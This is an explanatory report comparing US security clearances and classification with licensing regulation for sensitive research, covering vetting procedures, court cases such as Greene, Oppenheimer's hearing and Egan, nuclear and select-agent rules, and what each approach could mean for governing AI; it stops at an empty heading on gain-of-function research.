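# Security clearances and regulation as ways of governing sensitive science, and what each could do for AI

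## What are classification, security clearance and regulation?

Governments control dangerous or strategically valuable research in two main ways. They can restrict who sees the information by classifying it (formally marking it as secret) and showing it only to people with a security clearance, an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a given level. Nuclear weapons designers, for example, hold clearances. Governments can also regulate an activity by setting legally binding requirements for it, often including a licence that people must hold before they start. Hospitals that treat tumours with radioactive sources hold such licences. This choice is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). According to press reports in December 2026, the US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, is considering clearances for AI work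 on code-breaking.

### What makes information classified

In the United States, the president sets almost all the rules on classification. Congress wrote a separate regime for nuclear weapons information, which the law calls Restricted Data. An executive order, which is a president's directive to the executive branch, governs nearly everything else (Lauren Harper, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). The current order is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which has stayed in force through three changes of president. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, named it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), and was still issuing guidance on classified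 material at the end of September.

Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions are all met. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Finally, the official must have reason to expect that disclosure could damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

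The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure could cause. Confidential is for information whose disclosure could cause "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The order gives no scale for distinguishing serious from exceptionally grave damage, so the classifier has to judge. An official who has significant doubt about the level must pick the lower one, and an official who has significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all must not classify it. The classifier also sets a date or event that ends the classification. The default is ten years, which can be extended to as many as 25 if the subject calls for it, with exceptions for such things as the identities of spies and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

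Only the president, the vice president, agency heads, other officials whom the president designates, and people to whom they have delegated the power in writing can make these original classification decisions. Far more people do derivative classification, which requires no such authority. An employee does it when summarising a Secret report, or following an agency's written guide to what is secret, and carrying the marking over into the new document. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for 2017, a ratio of more than 800 to one. Those counts are rough, and ISOO has published no government-wide figures since because the agencies' data were so poor.

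One of the two limits in the Obama administration's order that matter most to scientists is that the government must own or control the information. If a privately funded university chemist discovers something alarming, no official can classify it under this order, however much harm publication might do. But when the terms of a government contract or grant put a scientist's records under an agency's control, the order treats them as the agency's records. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order's definitions don't include "control", which leaves room for argument about arrangements looser than a contract.

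The other limit protects basic science by barring officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". Number theory is basic research, but an official could decide that government-funded work with a bearing on codes is clearly related, since cryptology is on the order's own list of categories. An official may also classify a compilation of unclassified items, even public ones, if together they reveal a connection that meets the order's tests and that none of them reveals alone.

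### How a physicist gets a clearance

Suppose a physicist finishing a doctorate accepts a job involving Secret test data at a company that builds underwater sensors for the Navy. The physicist cannot apply for a clearance alone, according to the *FAQs* for company security officers from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most American vetting. The company decides whether the job requires access to classified information under a classified contract. It may then put forward someone it already employs, or a candidate who has accepted a written offer and will start within 30 days of getting the clearance. A friend who holds a clearance cannot nominate the physicist either, according to the *FAQs* on DCSA's adjudication service, because the requirement comes from the job.

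Under the Obama administration's order, agencies must establish that someone needs access before they begin clearance procedures, and must give access to no more people than their mission requires. Each additional cleared person is another possible source of leaks and another background to investigate. So a scientist without a classified job cannot get a clearance first and find a use for it later, as someone can with a pilot's licence.

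The physicist's employer needs a clearance too, because the government will process an industrial employee only at a company that holds a facility clearance, an official finding that a company or site may hold classified information. Secret test data will sit on the company's premises and computers, under managers who can give the physicist orders, so vetting the physicist would do little good if nobody had vetted the company. At a minimum, the senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must hold clearances. According to DCSA, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance; a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must have a genuine need. A start-up with no government work therefore cannot get a facility clearance, however skilled its staff.

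Once the physicist has a sponsor, vetting takes up to six steps, from job offer to continuous checks, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide that Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the think tank RAND prepared for the US government. After the offer, the physicist fills in a long questionnaire, which asks for a ten-year employment history with no gaps in the record and for details of relatives, foreign contacts and any illegal drug use. The physicist usually has to supply fingerprints too. The sponsoring agency then does a first screening of credit, citizenship and law-enforcement records. Some agencies then grant an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time.

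Next an investigator checks the answers, collects records, and may interview the physicist, references and other contacts. According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025), the agency conducts more than 95 percent of the government's background investigations and completed over 2.6 million in fiscal year 2025. That total includes ordinary employment checks as well as clearances.

The investigator's file goes to an adjudicator, who makes the decision using 13 published guidelines. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) lists them: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. The adjudicator is supposed to weigh the whole person, good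 and bad, and very little disqualifies automatically. An old debt that the physicist is paying off will probably not matter, but hiding it might. Current marijuana use generally rules a person out, even in states that allow it, because federal law applies. Applicants must also be US citizens, with rare and limited exceptions, which constrains a science that recruits from all over the world.

All 13 guidelines concern whether the physicist is likely to keep secrets and avoid becoming vulnerable to pressure. None concerns whether the physicist is good at physics, or whether the planned research is safe or wise. Agencies can reach different decisions about similar people because each weighs the risk to its own mission. Certain intelligence and law-enforcement agencies also use a polygraph. The process can take several months or longer.

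After a favourable decision, the physicist must still sign a nondisclosure agreement, attend any required security briefing and have a need to know before seeing classified information. The Obama administration's order defines a need to know as a determination within the executive branch that the recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A Secret clearance and a need for sonar data do not entitle a physicist to see Secret reactor data. The government puts the most sensitive intelligence in a further category, Sensitive Compartmented Information, which even people with Top Secret clearances can see only after special approval.

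The checks continue from then on. Until recently the government reinvestigated clearance holders every five to ten years. Walsh and colleagues explain that an automated system now regularly searches databases for signs of trouble, including terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and arrests, and that the physicist fills in an updated questionnaire every five years. Vetted people must also report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by others. DCSA counted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under this kind of monitoring in fiscal 2025. If the physicist moves to a job with no classified work, the clearance may become inactive, though the finding of eligibility stays valid for a set period.

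Only the government, not the employer, can grant or revoke a clearance. A contractor's employee who loses a clearance may request a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, cross-examine witnesses, and then go to an appeal board. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency describes the board's decision as final, and courts seldom reconsider its merits. Because the job often requires a clearance, the employee may well lose the job too.

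### How the same physicist gets a licence

Now suppose the physicist has left the Navy contractor for a private laboratory and wants a strong source of caesium-137, a radioactive metal, to calibrate detectors. Nothing about caesium-137 is secret, and any nuclear physics textbook gives its half-life. The government worries that a careless owner could expose the staff to radiation, or that a thief could steal the source.

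In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress barred people from possessing radioactive material of this sort without authorisation from a federal agency. That agency is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although in most states a state agency does the routine licensing under an agreement with the Commission. The Commission fills in the details of the statute with rules, which are binding texts that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. An agency ordinarily publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone, and then publishes a final version. The rule binds everyone who does what it covers, whether or not they have any dealings with the government. It also sets out exemptions, such as the one that lets householders keep the speck of americium in a smoke detector without a licence.

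The laboratory applies for the licence itself, with no sponsor. Its application describes the material and quantity, the purpose, the training of the people who will handle the source, the room and its shielding, and the disposal plans. Officials check the application against published criteria. If it meets the criteria, they issue a licence with conditions, such as a limit on the amount of material or a schedule of leak tests.

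Inspectors can then visit to check that the source is where it should be and that the laboratory has kept its radiation records. If they find violations, the Commission can order the work to stop, suspend or revoke the licence, or impose a fine. Congress set the maximum fine at $100,000 per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately, and inflation adjustments have since raised it. People who wilfully break the rules can be prosecuted. A laboratory that never applied for a licence can also be penalised, because possessing the source without one is itself a violation.

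A licence can require background checks like those used for security clearances. For the largest radioactive sources, the Commission's rules require a laboratory to fingerprint staff and check their backgrounds before giving them unescorted access. But the laboratory, rather than the government, decides whom to approve, and approval gives staff access to a dangerous object rather than to secret information.

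The physicist's clearance controls what the physicist can learn from the government and repeat to others. It does not make the research a licensed activity, so a competitor without a clearance can develop a similar sensor from the open literature. The licence controls what the laboratory does with a piece of caesium but leaves the physicist free to publish the results. A physicist refused a clearance cannot read the Navy's data but can lawfully study underwater acoustics elsewhere, while a laboratory refused a licence cannot lawfully use the caesium at all, whoever is paying for the work.

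## How do clearance rules differ in law from licences and statutes?

A clearance is the US government's decision to trust someone with its own secrets, whereas a licence lets someone do what the law would otherwise forbid. Most of the legal differences between American security rules and regulation follow from that.

| | Security rules | Licences and statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Mainly the president's constitutional powers; a statute for nuclear weapons information | A statute, plus the rules an agency issues under it |
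| What triggers the duty | Access to government secrets | Doing the activity |
| Who is bound | People and companies that accept the terms in return for access | Everyone who does the activity |
| What the government can demand | Vetting, secrecy, secure premises, reports on contacts and travel | Safety measures, training, records, inspections, limits on the work |
| How the government makes the rules | Executive orders, directives and contract terms, often without public comment | Votes in Congress, then usually public comment on an agency's draft |
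| How to challenge a decision | Appeal within the executive branch; courts may check procedure but not whether the person deserved trust | Appeal within the agency, then a court that can examine the agency's evidence and reasoning |
| Penalty | Loss of access, and often of the job or contract; prosecution for some leaks | Fines, loss of the licence, prosecution for wilful violations |

### Where the power comes from

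The president's authority over clearances comes mainly from the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. The Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that this authority "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". A president can therefore change who qualifies for a clearance by signing an order.

A regulator can license only what a statute allows it to. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license caesium, but the Commission could not start licensing lasers, even dangerous ones. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that courts have also become stricter about how they read such statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because the agency could not show that Congress had clearly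 authorised anything so far-reaching. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organisations, conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license the most capable AI models.

### Whom the rules reach and what they demand

A company comes under security rules by agreeing to them. The Supreme Court case *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) provides an example. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, joined the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO), a private manufacturer in Maryland, in 1937 and became its general manager. He designed a rocket launcher and sped up the development of an electronic flight simulator, and the Navy used both for years.

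In 1951, ERCO took on a classified research project for the Navy and signed a security agreement promising to follow the Defense Department's Industrial Security Manual. The manual required it to keep anyone the military named out of the parts of its plants where it did military work. In April 1953, the Navy named Greene. ERCO's president wrote back that losing him was "a serious blow to company operations" and asked for a meeting, which the Navy refused. ERCO let Greene go because it had no work he could do without access.

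No statute required ERCO to get the Navy's approval to make flight simulators. A competitor that sold only to civilian flying schools could have hired Greene the next day. The Navy had power over ERCO because it was a customer whose terms ERCO had accepted.

A licence requirement applies to people who never accepted anything. A laboratory that wants caesium-137 cannot escape it by turning down a contract.

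Officials also ask different questions when they license an activity than when they clear a person. A licensing official who reviews the caesium application asks about shielding and training. The boards that considered Greene's clearance asked about his former wife's opinions, the books in their home, his visits to the Russian embassy and a conversation about China. These questions have some bearing on whether a person might pass secrets to a foreign government, though they would be irrelevant to whether a flight simulator is safe.

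### How the government makes the rules

Before a federal agency imposes a new duty, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, normally requires it to publish a draft rule and take public comments, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for its rules. This process, called notice and comment, lets the people who will have to obey a rule point out mistakes, and it gives judges a written record to examine if someone sues.

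It is also slow. Mark and Scher list the stages for an important rule:

- The White House office that reviews regulations can take up to 90 days over the draft.
- The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 if the rule is complex.
- The agency answers the comments and writes the final version, with no fixed limit.
- The White House office can take up to another 90 days over that version.

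With a 60-day comment period, the reviews and comments alone can take 240 days. With a 180-day period, they can take 360.

An agency also needs White House approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people, as it would with a licence application form. Mark and Scher say that this can take up to 208 days. The stages they list add up to 268 days, but their total leaves out a final 60-day review. An agency can do some of this work while the rule is out for comment, so the approval and rulemaking periods can overlap. Most of these figures are upper limits, and Mark and Scher use them to argue that Congress should exempt AI rules from much of the process.

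Clearance rules can usually avoid notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts from this process rules about military and foreign affairs functions, agency management and personnel, and government property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. A rule on who may see Navy sonar data concerns a military function. If it applies to Navy employees, it also concerns personnel, and if it applies to companies like ERCO, it also concerns contracts. The president needs no exemption because the Supreme Court does not count the president as an agency under the Act.

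Greene's case shows how quickly security rules can change. In December 1951, a military board revoked his clearances. He appealed to a second board, which heard him and his witnesses in January 1952 and cleared him for Secret work six days later. On 27 March 1953, the secretary of defense abolished both boards by memorandum and told the armed services to set up new ones. Three weeks later, before the new boards existed, the secretary of the Navy reviewed Greene's file and barred him without a hearing. A regulator could hardly have abolished its appeal procedure and ruled against a licence holder within a month.

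Regulators can also sometimes move fast, because they may skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 survey by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which found that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. In 2004, a federal appeals court accepted this shortcut for rules that let aviation officials take away pilots' certificates on security grounds, even though the government had issued the rules more than a year after the attacks of September 2001. But the shortcut is risky. A judge struck down the government's COVID-19 mask requirement for public transport partly because officials had not justified skipping public comment.

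### The Oppenheimer hearing

The best-known use of clearance discretion against a scientist was against J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954. He had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and was still a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. Officials had known for years that his wife, his brother and several friends had been members of the Communist Party. In 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have", because the project could not do without him. The Commission reviewed the case in 1947 and voted unanimously to clear him.

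By 1953, Oppenheimer had powerful opponents. He had argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and he had embarrassed Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, in front of Congress. The Commission suspended his clearance. He refused to give it up voluntarily, so a three-member panel held a hearing that lasted about four weeks. The panel heard about his friends, his advice on the hydrogen bomb, and a story he had told security officers in 1943, and later admitted partly inventing, about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union.

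The panel found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with atomic secrets, but it recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June 1954, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

The government already had most of the evidence against Oppenheimer when it cleared him in 1947. To withdraw his clearance, it had to show only that it no longer wished to trust him, not that he had broken a rule. Nobody fined or prosecuted him. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and was free to publish physics, but he could no longer see nuclear secrets or advise the government on them. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, nullified the decision because of what she called a "flawed process".

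### What a court will review

The government called no witnesses at Greene's 1952 hearing, so he could not cross-examine anyone. The board members relied on reports of what informants had told investigators, and they had apparently met neither the informants nor the investigators. Greene explained that the suspected Communists were friends of his former wife. He also said he had gone to the Russian embassy to sell ERCO's products, which the company's executives confirmed. After the Navy barred him in 1953, one of the new boards heard his case and upheld the decision. He could not find another job as an aeronautical engineer, and he went to court.

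In 1959, the Supreme Court ruled for Greene, holding that neither the president nor Congress had authorised the Defense Department to take away people's livelihoods without letting them confront their accusers. It did not decide whether the Constitution gave him that right. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that provided the missing authority and gave contractors' employees a hearing, with a limited right to cross-examine witnesses. The hearings that contractors' employees can request today began with that order.

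The Court set out the limits on judges much more firmly in *Egan*. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy base in Washington state that repaired Trident nuclear submarines. Every job there required a clearance, and he could not board a submarine until the Navy had finished investigating him. In 1983, the Navy refused him a clearance. It cited convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had not disclosed, and his past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had misunderstood the form, and that he had not had a problem with alcohol for three years, but the Navy dismissed him.

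Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. One of its officials found in his favour because the Navy had not shown that it had weighed the evidence reasonably. The full Board then ruled that it had no power to review how the Navy had weighed the evidence or to decide whether Egan deserved a clearance, and in 1988 the Supreme Court agreed. The Board could still check whether the Navy had really denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure.

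The Court gave two main reasons. The first was that nobody has a right to a clearance, since officials should grant one only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The second was that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, which outsiders without security expertise are poorly equipped to review. The Court admitted that such predictions are "an inexact science at best", and used this to support leaving the decision to the agency responsible for the secrets, although it could also be an argument for more review.

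Officials often cite *Egan* as proof that the president has unchecked control over secrets. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that this reading is too broad. The case was about what powers Congress had meant to give the Board, and the Court's discussion of presidential power went beyond that question. The Court also wrote that judges are reluctant to intervene in national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". If Fisher is right, Congress could give scientists who lose their clearances a fuller appeal.

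Four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court left courts more room to review agency decisions in a related case, *Webster, Director of Central Intelligence v. Doe* (1988). An electronics technician at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), known in court as John Doe, told a security officer in 1982 that he was gay. A polygraph examiner concluded that he was truthful when he denied having sex with foreign nationals or disclosing secrets to his partners. The agency decided that his homosexuality was a security threat, would not explain why, and dismissed him.

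The statute then in force let the CIA's director dismiss anyone whenever the director should "deem" it necessary or advisable. The Court held that it had no standard for judging such a decision, so Doe could not challenge his dismissal as unreasonable, though he could still argue that it violated the Constitution. Congress would have to speak very clearly to take away that right, and it had not. The government also conceded that a court could check whether the agency had followed its own regulations.

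*Webster* was about a dismissal rather than a clearance, and courts still disagree about whether someone who loses a clearance can bring a constitutional claim. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), an intelligence officer at the Federal Bureau of Investigation argued that he had lost his clearance because of his race, his national origin and things he had said. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported that the court refused to hear any of these claims because of *Egan*. In April 2026, another appeals court rejected a disabled job applicant's claim that the Department of Homeland Security had delayed his clearance in retaliation for earlier discrimination complaints. According to Bloomberg Law (2026), the judges thought they could not decide the claim without scrutinising the clearance decision.

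A case about Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, has so far gone the other way. In March 2025, the president sent agencies a memorandum listing people, including Zaid, who should lose access to classified information (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). That December, the court ordered the government to restore his clearance while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) quoted the judge, Amir Ali, calling the revocation "retribution". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse explains that Ali could hear the case because Zaid was challenging the lack of individual consideration in revoking his clearance, not the government's judgement about the risk he posed.

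The government appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 14 May 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). It had not ruled by June. That same day, the court also heard a dispute over executive orders against four law firms. A government lawyer told the judges that they could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. If the court accepts that argument, a scientist who loses a clearance for criticising the government may have no remedy in court.

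A laboratory that loses a dispute over a licence is in a much better position. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers, violates the Constitution or ignores the required procedure. The court can also order an agency to take action that it has unreasonably delayed. Mark and Scher explain that, under the test for arbitrariness the Supreme Court has applied since 1983, an agency may lose if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused the caesium licence because an official had a vague suspicion about the laboratory's director, a judge could ask what the evidence was and cancel the refusal.

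Regulators also have some discretion that courts cannot review. In 1985, the Supreme Court held that judges could not make the Food and Drug Administration act against the use of certain drugs in executions, because Congress had given judges no standard for deciding when the agency should act. So a laboratory that is refused a licence can usually get a court to review the decision, but neighbours who think the regulator is too lenient may have more trouble getting a review.

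### What happens to people who break the rules

A person can lose a clearance without having broken any rule. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court gave the example of someone whose close relatives live in a country hostile to the United States. The government presents the loss as a precaution, not a punishment, but the practical effect on someone like Greene is much the same. Employers can suffer as well. In 1951, the military warned ERCO that the military's doubts about Greene put the company's own access to secrets at risk.

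To impose a fine or bring criminal charges for breaking licensing rules, the government has to show that the laboratory did something the rules forbid or failed to do something they require. It cannot fine a laboratory in good standing on an official's prediction that the laboratory will be careless next year.

Criminal law also protects secrets, and some of it applies to people who never agreed to keep them. When the Court decided Greene's case, two statutes already punished disclosure, though not research. One made it a crime to pass information about codes or intelligence activities to unauthorised people, and the other forbade government employees to give classified information to foreign agents.

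### One experiment in three laboratories

In 2000, Australian researchers studying fertility in rodents altered the mousepox virus and found that it could now infect mice vaccinated against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* reports that critics objected to publishing the result because it might help someone make a weapon. Suppose three American laboratories want to do a similar experiment, and no existing law requires a licence for it.

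The first is a private company that uses its own money and has no government contract. Security rules do not apply to it, so the government cannot insist on vetting the staff or choose who works on the project. Nor can the government classify the results under the president's order, because it neither owns nor controls them. Ordinary laws, such as those on workplace safety, still apply. Officials can ask the company to stop or to keep quiet, but the company can refuse. Nuclear weapons research would be different, because Congress has made some of that information secret even when a private person discovers it.

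The second company does the experiment under a classified Army contract to find out how an enemy might defeat a vaccine. It needs a facility clearance, and the scientists who handle the secrets need personal clearances. The Army can have a scientist excluded, as the Navy did with Greene, and can stop the company from publishing. Because the Army is paying, it can also write safety terms into the contract, such as a stronger containment laboratory or a right to halt the work. The Army can demand almost anything a licensing agency could, but only from this contractor and only for the work in the contract, and the company can turn down the job if it finds the terms too strict.

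Most government-funded science works differently. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Before awarding a grant or contract, the funding agency is supposed to decide whether national security requires controlling the results and, if so, to control them by classifying the work. Agencies are also supposed to review their grants periodically in case some of the work needs classifying. A university with an unclassified grant for the mousepox experiment could therefore publish its results unless a statute forbade it.

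For the third laboratory, suppose Congress has passed a law requiring a licence for any experiment likely to help a virus defeat a vaccine. The regulator can require a containment laboratory, trained staff, accident reports and inspections. It can refuse a licence if the experiment is too dangerous, and prosecute a laboratory that goes ahead without one. But it has to apply published criteria and defend its decision in court. If it also tried to stop the laboratory from publishing, it would have to overcome the constitutional presumption against prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication.

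The new law would cover both the private company and the Army's contractor, unless Congress exempted them. Tightening the Army's contract would not make the private company's experiment any safer. To guard against the altered virus escaping, the government needs a rule that covers every laboratory doing the work. Clearances deal more directly with the risk that an enemy might learn what the Army knows about its own vaccines.

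### Are clearance rules really non-regulatory?

Calling clearances a "non-regulatory" way of controlling research accurately describes how the duties arise, since a company takes them on by agreement and an outsider can ignore most of them. The label is also largely accurate about how the government makes the rules and how little judges will review, but it is misleading in three other respects.

Many clearance rules are regulations in form. By 1958, the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agencies' rules, contained the Defense Department's procedures for reviewing the clearances of contractors' employees. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court quoted the standard for granting a clearance from the Energy and Defense departments' sections of the Code. The main manual for contractors is now in the Code too, at part 117 of title 32.

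These published rules also bind the government. The Supreme Court held in *Service v. Dulles* (1957) that courts can make an agency follow its own regulations. An employee who cannot ask a judge whether an official was right to distrust them may still be able to complain that the official skipped a required step. Agencies can weaken this protection by writing exceptions into their rules. The CIA's regulations let the director dismiss people like Doe without following the usual steps.

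Clearance rules can also have the effect of a licence to practise a profession. Greene was free in theory to work as an aeronautical engineer anywhere that did not handle secrets, but the government admitted that losing his clearance had seriously damaged, if not destroyed, his chances of finding such work. In explaining why people should be able to see the evidence against them, the Supreme Court cited earlier cases about the regulation of railways and telephone companies. Security rules become less voluntary as more of a field's work requires secrets. A company with plenty of civilian customers can refuse a classified contract and carry on, but ERCO, which did classified work for several of the armed services, complied with the Navy's request even though it meant losing Greene, its general manager.

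## Which sensitive research fields use clearances, and which use licences?

American weapons scientists mostly work under clearances, because the government owns the secrets they use. Private laboratories that keep dangerous materials need licences or similar approvals, and university scientists mainly face conditions on their grants.

| Field | What the government controls | Main instrument | Who has to comply |
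|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Design information | Q or L clearance | Government staff and contractors |
| Nuclear power | Building and running reactors | Licence | Any company that wants a reactor |
| Uranium enrichment | The plant and its secret technology | Licence and clearances | The plant's owner and staff |
| The most dangerous pathogens | Possession, use and transfer | Registration and an FBI check | Every laboratory that keeps them |
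| Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous | Federal money | Funding conditions | Institutions that take the money |
| Military technology and advanced chips | Transfers to foreigners | Export licence, plus clearances for classified contracts | Companies and universities |
| Fundamental research | Secret results and, increasingly, foreign ties | Classification and funding conditions | Researchers with federal money |

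### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Congress made nuclear energy a government monopoly in 1946. In 1954 it let private companies own and run reactors if they had licences, but it kept weapons for the government. U.S. law still makes it illegal to make, possess or use a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though the government's own weapons programme is exempt. A company cannot apply for a licence to make a bomb, because it is a crime for private parties to build or possess one.

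Most nuclear weapons design happens at three Department of Energy laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. People who work with the designs need one of the department's own clearances, Q or L. Under the department's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), an order of 5 August, a Q covers nuclear weapon data at every level, up to Top Secret design information. An L covers Secret information about how the armed forces use the weapons, but only Confidential information about how the weapons work. An officer with an ordinary Top Secret clearance needs two extra briefings before seeing the most sensitive designs.

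A Q holder must also have a need to know, and the department divides some of its most sensitive data into categories called Sigmas. Sigma 20, for example, covers improvised nuclear devices, so a physicist who maintains existing warheads may never see it. The August order abolished Sigma 18, which had included complete weapon designs that could help another country build a bomb. Those designs are still secret, but they no longer have their own category.

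A company that wants a reactor must show the Commission how the reactor would behave in an accident, how it would affect its surroundings and how guards would protect it. The Commission also licenses the reactor's operators, who must pass a written examination and an operating test, whereas a Q clearance requires no test of competence. The owner checks the backgrounds of staff who will have unescorted access, as with the largest radioactive sources.

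After the 2001 anthrax attacks, the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which helps explain why secrecy has lasted in nuclear weapons design. Physicists around the world understand the principles of a warhead, but a country also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and every country that had built a bomb by then had needed a state programme. Few people outside such programmes have a reason to want the details published. With a reactor, by contrast, the main danger to the public is an accident. Secrecy does nothing to prevent accidents and might make them more likely, because engineers at competing companies need to learn from one another's mistakes. People who live nearby also want to know what could go wrong.

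Uranium enrichment requires both a licence and a clearance. The centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the government keeps their design secret even when a private company owns the plant. The company needs a licence to operate and a facility clearance to hold the secrets. Part 95 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules sets out how a licence holder gets that clearance and how it must protect Secret and Confidential information. The government is not allowed to send licence holders Top Secret information.

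One breach shows how clearances and licences work together. In September 2019, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited the company that runs the Urenco USA enrichment plant in New Mexico. A contractor's employee had deliberately taken a classified component from storage and put it in a colleague's lunchbox, and the component had left the site. The Commission treated this as a licence holder's violation of its rules, much as it would treat a missing radioactive source.

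The Department of Energy can issue an access permit to a company that has no government contract but needs some Restricted Data (classified nuclear information) for civilian nuclear work. Other industries have no equivalent. Under the department's rules in the eCFR, the permit does not clear anybody, so the company's staff still need their own clearances before they read any of the data.

### Dangerous pathogens

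In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, and five people died. Congress responded with laws that control who may keep the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which American law calls select agents. The list has several dozen entries, including anthrax, plague and the Ebola virus. The health and agriculture departments enforce the rules through the Federal Select Agent Program.

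A laboratory that wants to study plague must register with the programme, whoever is paying for the research. It must also appoint an official responsible for compliance, write a security plan, keep an inventory and let inspectors in. Registration lasts up to three years. A hospital that finds plague in a patient's blood sample does not have to register first, but it must report the discovery and promptly destroy the sample or send it to a registered laboratory. Keeping a select agent without registering is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

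Each person who will have access to the agents also needs a security risk assessment from the FBI. The applicant fills in a form and gives fingerprints, and the FBI searches its own and other agencies' records for specific disqualifications that Congress wrote into law. They include:

- a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- unlawful drug use;
- a past commitment to a mental institution;
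- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- links to terrorism;
- citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the applicant is a permanent US resident.

Approval lasts up to three years. As with a clearance, an employer has to put a named person forward, and the government vets them. But approval gives the person access to a germ, not to secrets, and a microbiologist who passes can publish the results of their research.

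The FBI mostly checks the applicant against a list of disqualifying criteria, whereas a clearance adjudicator weighs the whole person. A French or Indian citizen can pass the FBI's check, but a clearance ordinarily requires US citizenship. Someone who fails can appeal to the health or agriculture department, and can then challenge the department's decision in court because Congress made it a final agency action. Since *Egan*, a scientist who loses a clearance can seldom go to court.

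The programme is closer to a clearance system for the agents that could do the most damage, including anthrax and Ebola. Since 2012, laboratories have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and monitor them for signs of trouble afterwards. Each laboratory makes its own assessments, so two employers can judge the same microbiologist differently, as two agencies can with a clearance.

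Classification would suit most of this work badly. The National Academies found no clear line between the biology that defends against a weapon and the biology that could help make one. Most of the funding has come from civilian agencies and drug companies, and biologists have had little experience working with security officials since the United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme around 1970. At the time of the study, the American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals alone were publishing about 6,000 papers a year, and officials would have struggled to screen them all.

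Health officials can classify some biology research. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush gave the health and agriculture departments and the Environmental Protection Agency the power to classify information. The National Academies explain that the usual limits on classification still apply, so a university studying plague with its own money has to register its bacteria but can normally publish its findings.

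### Gain-of-function research

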